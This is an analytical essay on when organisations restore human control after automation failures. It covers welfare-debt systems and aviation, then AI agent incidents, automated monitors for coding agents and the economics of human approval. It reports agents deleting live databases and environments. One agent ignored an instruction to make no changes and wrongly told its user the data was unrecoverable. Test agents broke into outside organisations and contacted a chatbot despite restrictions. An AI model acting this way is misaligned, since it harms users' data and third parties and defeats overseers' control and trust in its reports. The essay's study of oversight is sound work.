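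In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also tried to give pilots back some routine flying. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, the FAA reported an increase in handling errors and warned that constant use of the autopilot does not maintain a pilot's skills. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, much as Bainbridge had recommended for operators in chemical plants. The alert was only advice, and three years later the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA still had no good way to ensure that airlines kept these skills up. The FAA issued fuller guidance in 2022, but this was not compulsory either.

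### Debts and fraud findings by computer

Governments have reversed automation more openly, usually after causing a great deal of harm. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme (2015 to 2019) searched for welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Someone might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Robodebt's averaging would assign them $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they would appear to have hidden $13,000. Government staff had previously done more of the checking, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

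The software worked as its designers intended, but the rule it applied was at fault. In November 2019, while losing a test case in the Federal Court, the government conceded that it could not lawfully raise a debt from averaged income alone. The next year it announced A$721 million in refunds. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and blamed ministers and senior officials, so this is one investigation that directly faulted the decision to automate. But more reliable automation soon took over part of the work. Australia now fills in people's income reports with payroll data from their employers, which shows when they were paid.

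Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in 2013, searched for fraud in unemployment claims. When a worker's records did not match an employer's, it sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the worker didn't answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case, and the penalty was four times the disputed sum. Claimants sued, and in 2015 the state stopped issuing fraud findings without human review.

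Michigan's experience includes a rare comparison between decisions with and without people. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), Robert Charette reports the results of the state's own review:

| How Michigan reached the finding of fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, if the two groups of cases were similar, but almost half of the fraud accusations were still wrong. The reviewers started from cases the computer had flagged, and Dietvorst's experiments suggest that seeing a machine's answer first would have influenced them. Besides requiring human involvement, Michigan needed a better way to choose whom to suspect.

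*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, in areas such as welfare, child protection and policing. Common reasons included the agencies' own doubts about whether a system worked, lawsuits, protests and critical press coverage, and several of these often applied at once. These cases do not show how often governments withdraw systems, because nobody knows how many similar systems remained in use. Cancelling a system also does not always return the work to people. A police force that stops using software to predict crimes, for example, may stop making the predictions altogether.

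### Conditions for restoring human control

Four conditions might explain why people regained some control in these cases.

| Case | Was the machine clearly at fault? | Was there a usable manual method? | Could a regulator or court compel a change? | Did a rival gain from delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Metro | Yes, but not the part that Metro switched off | Yes | Not in 2009 | No |
| USS John S. McCain | Partly | Yes | No | No |
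| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Not at high speed | Yes | Yes, Airbus |
| Robodebt | Yes, by design | Yes | Yes | No |
| MiDAS | Yes | Yes, though with many errors | Yes | No |

A clear machine fault does not always lead an organisation to restore manual control. Boeing kept MCAS, and Amazon had its faulty DNS automation running again within about eight days. Such a fault may still be close to necessary for a large return to manual control, since the engineer's failure in the Chatsworth rail accident led to more automation, while the machine fault in the Fort Totten accident led to less. The NTSB's final reports cannot explain this difference, because Congress and Metro both acted before the NTSB had finished.

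Restoring manual control seems to require a manual method almost by definition, but the quality of that method varies. Metro's operators were already in the cab with working controls, so they could take over the next day. The Ethiopian pilots had a manual method, but it failed when they needed it.

The role of legal compulsion varied between cases. Metro switched to manual driving on its own initiative, when federal officials had no power to order it. The regulator created later had more influence over the return to automatic driving, because Metro could not extend it to another line without the regulator's agreement. In Australia and Michigan, officials defended their systems against years of complaints and gave way only once they were in court.

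Lack of competition best fits the cases in which manual control came back. Metro, the Navy and the two governments could all become slower or more expensive without losing customers to a competitor. Uber had rivals when it put a second person in its test cars, but those cars were not yet a business. However, the four owners without rivals are also public bodies, which answer to courts, legislators and the press in ways that most companies do not, and this accountability would explain the table equally well. Lack of competition also does not ensure that people regain control, since Hong Kong's public hospitals mostly responded to failures with training.

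The Metro case suggests a fifth condition, which is how difficult it is to switch the automation back on. Amazon could do that within days, but Metro had to retrain its operators, inspect its equipment and obtain a regulator's consent for each stage. Every year of delay also left fewer staff who knew how automatic driving worked. Metro kept human drivers for so long largely because restoring automatic driving was difficult, and it never announced that it thought people drove better.

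## What companies changed after AI agents damaged live systems

Software companies can usually switch a failed tool back on much faster than Metro could. Since 2025, AI agents have deleted data, disrupted services and broken into other organisations' computers. The companies responsible have mostly limited what agents can access. Some also added human approval or temporarily paused training. Amazon, which announced the clearest new human check, has since argued that people are poor at approving agents' actions.

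An AI agent uses a language model to decide what to do, and acts through other software, such as a database or a cloud account. Its permissions determine what it can read, change or delete there. The agent may have its own permissions or use those of the person using it.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, what they spend, failed in one of two regions in mainland China. People who spoke to the Financial Times said it was down for 13 hours. The newspaper's February 2026 article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. One source said the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", as quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

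Amazon acknowledged the interruption but blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with such tools.

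The two accounts of the cause conflict less than they seem to. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. Wrong permissions explain why the damage was possible, but they do not show that an engineer working by hand would have been as likely to delete a live environment. If the agent did choose to delete it, "coincidence" seems too strong.

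The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. If a colleague must approve access first, the review is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense and counts as restored human control. But The Stack noted that Amazon did not say whether the rule covered access for an agent. Even if it does, the colleague who approves access may not see each command the agent then runs.

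### A sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app were down for nearly six hours after a faulty software update. In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had asked staff to attend a usually optional meeting about recent failures. He told them in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

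According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, the briefing described a "trend of incidents" and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon rejected much of this. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

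Treadwell may have announced a rule for his own division that never took effect, or the newspaper may have misread his note. Neither account shows which happened, so the sign-off can't be counted as a confirmed return to human control. The idea was reasonable, because a senior engineer might well have known that the wiki was out of date.

PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out, though, that the rule would have added work for a much smaller staff, as Amazon had reportedly laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. AI also increases the number of changes to check. In Computertrends' *McLaren Stanley (Amazon): AI programátory nenahrazuje, ale mění jejich roli*, a July 2026 interview, the interviewer says the Amazon engineer's teams release software 4.5 times as often as before.

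Suppose a senior engineer checks ten changes a day and spends 15 minutes on each, which takes two and a half hours. If changes increase as much as those releases did, there will be 45 a day, and checking them will take more than 11 hours. The engineer will have to rush or leave some unchecked. When the interviewer asked how his teams maintained quality, Stanley pointed to automated tests that run every time someone saves the code.

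Amazon's later statements do not suggest a lasting sign-off rule. In October 2026, Terkowitz published a memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026), urging engineers to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible and warning that any definition of good AI-assisted engineering would soon look outdated and could slow the company down. The memo is only indirect evidence about approvals because it concerns what Amazon expects of its engineers, but a company with this view has little reason to adopt a permanent rule about who must check what.

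### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds apps for people, including those who cannot program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that the agent had deleted his app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no changes without his permission. The agent told him that the data could not be recovered, but he later recovered it.

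Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate the database an agent uses for development from the one customers use. Replit was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat but not change anything. Masad reminded users that they could restore a project from backups.

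Lemkin's instruction resembled an administrative control in the hierarchy of controls, because it worked only if the agent followed it. Separate databases are more like an engineering control, such as a fence. AWS makes a similar distinction in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which recommends starting with fixed controls outside the agent instead of relying on instructions to it.

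The planning mode is different because it restores some human control. In this mode, the agent can only propose changes until the user lets it act. But users must choose the mode, and someone in a hurry to finish an app may not.

### Tests that reached real organisations

The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were more serious because agents attacked organisations unconnected to their work. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

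Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI only discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. To stop the agents in time, someone with the power to do so would also have needed to know what the agents were doing.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been wrongly configured. Like Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage, this attributes the fault to how people set up the system. The criticism is fair, and better containment is a natural response to it. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported.

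Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had imposed a two-week pause on training intended for models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also paused any internal work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet strengthened controls. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

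OpenAI began a second, broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that it came after an agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

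That month, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

### Sorting the responses

The table includes Amazon's reported sign-off rule only for completeness.

| Class of remedy | What the companies announced or reportedly did |
|---|---|
| Manual operation restored | None |
| Human approval or supervision added | Amazon: peer review for production access; senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (reported, but denied by Amazon). Replit: a planning-only mode |
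| Procedural remedy | Amazon: updated guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic: outside evaluators |
| Automated safeguard | Replit: separate databases. OpenAI: tighter containment |
| Withdrawal of the system | OpenAI and Anthropic: temporary pauses in training and testing. OpenAI: a shelved release |

People decide to pause the training of a large language model, but they do not take over the work while it is stopped. These pauses therefore count as temporary withdrawal, like the eight days in 2025 when Amazon froze its DNS automation.

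Outside evaluators are harder to classify. They could find problems that the company's own staff had missed or preferred to ignore. If they could also stop a training run, they would count as human supervision. Otherwise, they are closer to the manager who reads the pharmacy machine's log every Friday. Automatic monitoring, like the cameras that watch drivers, is an automated safeguard only if it can act by itself, in this case by halting an agent.

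### Why coding tools ask less often

Makers of coding tools were removing approvals while some other companies were adding them. Many of these tools need the user's approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such requests. It introduced an "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After repeated blocks, the tool stops and prompts the user.

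The 93% figure alone does not show how well people were checking, because a careful user could easily have the same approval rate as a careless one. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the user approves 930, the 70 refusals might include all ten dangerous requests or none of them.

Anthropic also reported that the automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At that rate it would catch about eight of the ten dangerous requests in the example, though 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. That may be better than a tired user would do and worse than an attentive one. Anthropic presents auto mode as an improvement on running without checks and does not claim that it can replace careful human review of critical systems.

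Companies can also reduce permission requests by limiting what the agent can access. In October 2025, Anthropic said that confining Claude Code to approved files and network connections had cut these requests by 84% in internal use. This is probably the better place to start, because if an agent cannot reach a live database, no person or program has to judge whether the agent should delete it.

Users also choose to stop approving each step. In a study of Claude Code published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had replaced a gate with a switch. That may be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but interrupting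 an agent can't restore a database it has already deleted.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code when a small set-up mistake on his new laptop led the agent to erase the live site and years of course data (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). He recovered the data with help from AWS. He later wrote that by letting the agent handle the changes from start to finish, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

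Distrust of AI-written code does not seem to be enough to make developers check it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code and benefits from such findings. An Amazon engineer similarly told Nolan that people become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

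### Which checks are meant to last

By June 2026, Amazon was itself arguing against frequent approvals. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president in Amazon's security division, says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that people asked to approve agents' actions do it well at first but "pretty quickly" do a poor job. He compares them with nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

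Amazon prefers several layers of automatic limits. Some forbid destructive actions, others cap what each agent may do, and others narrow its permissions to suit the task. Brandwine also wants the person who deploys an agent to remain responsible for what it does. That is fair if the person chose the agent's limits, but an engineer whose employer expects everyone to use AI has less choice and could become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

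AWS still wants a person to decide when an agent proposes something with serious consequences, such as changing valuable live data or making a payment. That requirement would cover a case like the Kiro outage. But AWS says that even for these actions, a company can move from approving them beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and eventually let the agent act alone, as it collects evidence that its people and its agent agree. AWS adds that "this progression isn't one-way" and that companies should be ready to bring oversight back. The boundaries it expects to remain for the foreseeable future are automatic.

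Amazon's products follow the same approach. In November 2026, Matt Garman, the head of AWS, argued that well-engineered limits matter more than a kill switch, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. He wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. If, as employees said, the Kiro agent already had the same permissions as its operator, matching them would not have prevented the outage, though giving the agent fewer might have. A week after Garman's remarks, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that keeps agents within rules set by the company using them, according to Faisal's *AWS re:Invent* (2026).

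Peer review for access to live systems is the measure most likely to last. Such requests are fairly rare and the damage can be severe, so a colleague has the time and a reason to check each one carefully. Requiring approval for every AI-assisted change is much less likely to last, because the number of changes keeps growing. The training pauses were meant to be temporary, since OpenAI planned to resume once it had better safeguards, and a company that pauses voluntarily can also change its mind about when to pause.

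## Whether competition rewards human oversight

A firm that pays people to approve its machines' actions has to compete with firms that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to correct this, because firms that give up too much control will suffer for it. But one firm's failure changes a whole market only if the lesson spreads. Careless firms could go out of business, rivals could copy what the failed firm learned, or regulators could impose the remedy on everyone. Whether these changes favour human approval depends largely on what approval costs.

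### What a sensible firm would buy

Suppose a firm processes 10 million payments a year by computer. Each year it has a 2% chance of a serious failure that would cost $400 million, an average loss of $8 million a year. It can add an automated check or have people approve payments.

| Per year | No safeguard | Automated check | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
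| Chance of a failure | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average loss from failures | $8 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Net gain over no safeguard | – | $3 million | $1 million |

The firm picks the check, although this leaves it with twice the risk of failure that it would have with human approval. Approval costs $4 million more than the check and lowers the chance of failure by another half a percentage point, so it is worth the extra money only if a failure would cost the firm more than $800 million.

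The firm could also use both the check and the approvers. If the approvers caught three-quarters of the failures that got past the check, the yearly chance of a failure would fall from 1% to 0.25%. That would save another $3 million a year, but the approvers would still cost $5 million. Adding them to the check would pay only if a failure cost more than about $667 million.

Approval also takes time. If the delay loses the firm 20 cents of business per payment, approval costs another $2 million a year and leaves the firm $1 million worse off than having no safeguard. The loss at which approval is better than the automated check rises to $1.2 billion. The cost of the delay could grow as other firms automate. Kulveit and colleagues cite a classification of AI risks by Critch and Russell (2023), in which companies face pressure to deal with fully automated partners because those deals close faster.

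Owners also can't lose more than their firm is worth. If the firm is worth $600 million and a failure would do $2 billion of damage, most of that damage would fall on other people, and the owners would still have reason to choose the check.

Human approval would beat the automated check, even at the original loss of $400 million, if it cost less than $3 million a year and caused no delay. These conditions are most likely where decisions are rare and important, such as giving an engineer access to Amazon's live systems.

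### The firms that disappeared

Failures would have to be fairly common to drive careless firms out of business. With a 2% risk of failure each year, about 82% of firms with no safeguard would get through ten years without one. Each would have spent $50 million less than a rival that required human approval, and could have used the money to cut prices or expand.

Knight Capital is one of the few firms that an automation failure nearly destroyed. Getco, an automated trading firm that had helped to rescue it, merged with it in 2013, and Virtu, another automated trader, bought the combined company in 2017. Knight's shareholders lost heavily because the firm lacked limits, so carelessness did have a financial cost. But the business went to other firms that trade by computer, and nothing suggests that people approved a larger share of the trades afterwards.

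The history of self-driving cars is no kinder to human supervision:

| Company | Supervision | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | One safety driver at the time of the 2018 crash, then two people in each car | Agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Argo AI | Mostly safety drivers | Its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, closed it in 2022 |
| Cruise | Nobody in the car at the time of the 2023 crash | General Motors ended the robotaxi project in 2024 |
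| Waymo | Safety drivers at first, later only remote staff | Carrying passengers in several cities by early 2026 |

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Waymo's success as an example of the market rewarding caution, and they may be right. But Waymo was also the first company that California allowed to test without a safety driver. If caution helped Waymo, it was caution about when to remove the driver, not whether to. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit even though it kept people in its cars, and Cruise closed after taking them out.

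Four companies are far too few to show what the market rewards. Waymo had Alphabet's money, and Ford gave up on Argo because profits looked too distant, not because of a crash. Firms can also avoid failure by luck, and an observer could easily conclude that they had found a safe way to operate. If five firms had no safeguard and each ran the invented 2% yearly risk, there would be a 36% chance that none of them failed in ten years.

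### What firms learn, and for how long

A remedy could spread because organisations copy one another, without any of them going out of business, and there is good evidence that organisations learn from failure. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. The size of the failure and the organisation's earlier experience also affected how well it learned.

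Rocketry is a favourable setting for this because failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", according to CU Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A payments firm can conceal a near miss. Performance can also improve without more human control. Since 2017 some American rockets have carried a computer that destroys them if they stray off course, a decision that an officer on the ground used to make.

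Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, are less optimistic about how long the effects of a failure last. They argue that a serious error pushes a firm towards safety and away from aims such as efficiency and innovation, but that the firm later drifts back. They tested this on 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Companies applied for significantly fewer patents after such an error and tested their drugs more, according to Avnet's *Never Again…*, a summary by one of the researchers.

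In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, Polidoro explains that firms drift back because the press and public lose interest, and early success in preventing a repeat makes firms feel safer than they are. New products or cost cuts then seem more urgent. UT Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) extends the finding to organisations "across all industries", which is a broad conclusion to draw from evidence on drug companies.

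The two studies are compatible, because a firm can remember what went wrong long after it has stopped paying to prevent it. Human approval is particularly likely to be cut, because its cost comes up in every budget and the approvers seem to have achieved nothing in a year without failures. An automated check is cheaper to keep and usually stays in place until someone changes it, as happened at Citigroup.

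Neither study measured whether rivals copied human oversight. Copying can fail even within one company. Citigroup's New York desk had a block on oversized baskets, but the company did not give its European desk the same block.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Few companies publicly explain how their rivals affect what they spend on safety. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause AI development under certain conditions. The case shows how a company reasons when a safeguard could make it lose its place in the market, although no automation failure prompted the change and a pause would not have restored human control.

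Anthropic's September 2023 policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main reason for the change: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

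Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the higher security standards alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, estimated in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that meeting those standards in time might have required pausing for years. He thought that a company which paused alone, without convincing evidence of danger, would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

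In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them. In both situations, Anthropic would lose much less ground to competitors by waiting. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to pause.

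Some critics felt misled. One wrote in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. They argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the policy whenever it changes its mind. Karnofsky replied that his writing on such policies had always discussed escape clauses and had relied on regulation, not voluntary pauses.

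Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked comparable ones. They think the new policy makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly said that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and that he appreciated the honesty. Williams and Freund's strongest objection is that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone.

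Other parts of Anthropic's policy did spread. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, which then served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Rivals and regulators mainly copied the practice of publishing a plan for assessing and managing risks, which costs far less than stopping work.

Even so, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

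Investors did not seem to object to the delay. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is evidence against the view that markets always punish restraint, but it covers only one day's trading. inews24's Korean report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등* (2026) says that some analysts credited the safety measures, but that bargain hunters had probably also bought shares after they fell below their offer price the week before. Alphabet's shares also rose, by 7.4%, though it had announced no such delay. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption, so some investors may have bought shares because of its AI's capabilities.

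Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can reward safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen this first-hand, but he also has an interest in believing it, and he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". In the same essay he asks for legislation to slow development across the industry, so he evidently doesn't expect recruitment to be enough.

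### Customers, insurers and laws that pay for a person

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually reduce human involvement throughout the economy. The invented payments firm shows how this could happen without anyone being reckless, since each firm only has to choose the cheaper safeguard. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection to how far the process would go, but even if progress stopped tomorrow, the firm's automated check would still cost $4 million a year less than its approvers.

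The best argument against Kulveit and colleagues is that insurers or customers may pay for human approval. In the invented example, human approval that causes no delay leaves the firm only $2 million a year worse off than the automated check. An insurer could close that gap by offering a slightly larger discount to firms with human approvers. Customers could also do so if they were willing to pay just over 20 cents more per payment to have a person review each one. The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that some customers might, at least after seeing the machine make mistakes.

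Insurers are perhaps better placed than customers to judge whether human approval is worth the money. They see claims from many firms, so they could compare firms that have approvers with firms that don't, which no single firm can do when failures are this rare. Their discounts would encourage human approval only if the comparison favoured it, and they could equally well end up rewarding the automated check.

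A law can remove the competitive disadvantage of human oversight by requiring it of every company. American airlines must put at least two pilots in the cockpit, so none of them can undercut the others by flying with one. The EU's AI Act should have a similar effect on remote biometric identification once its rule requiring two people to confirm a match takes effect. Such laws work less well where companies can move to places with weaker rules. After Uber's crash, for example, Arizona remained laxer than Pennsylvania about safety drivers.

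Lawmakers and regulators don't always favour human oversight, either. Congress required automatic braking after the Chatsworth rail crash, and the SEC faulted Knight partly for relying on human monitoring. A compulsory remedy protects firms that rely on human oversight only if the remedy includes it.

Outside payment can also fail to produce careful oversight. A firm that earns a discount for having an approver gains nothing extra by giving that person enough time to think, so it has a reason to hire as few approvers as the insurer or the law allows. The rubber-stamping Green describes could therefore persist even in a market willing to pay for oversight. To prevent this, the insurer or regulator would have to test the approvers, for instance by inserting faulty payments and counting how many they stop.

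Payers can also change what they pay for. Medicare, the American public health insurer, pays doctors a fee for interpreting scans, which gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors reading them even if software could do it. But since the early 2020s it has also paid for a test for diabetic eye disease in which software makes the diagnosis and no doctor reads the images.
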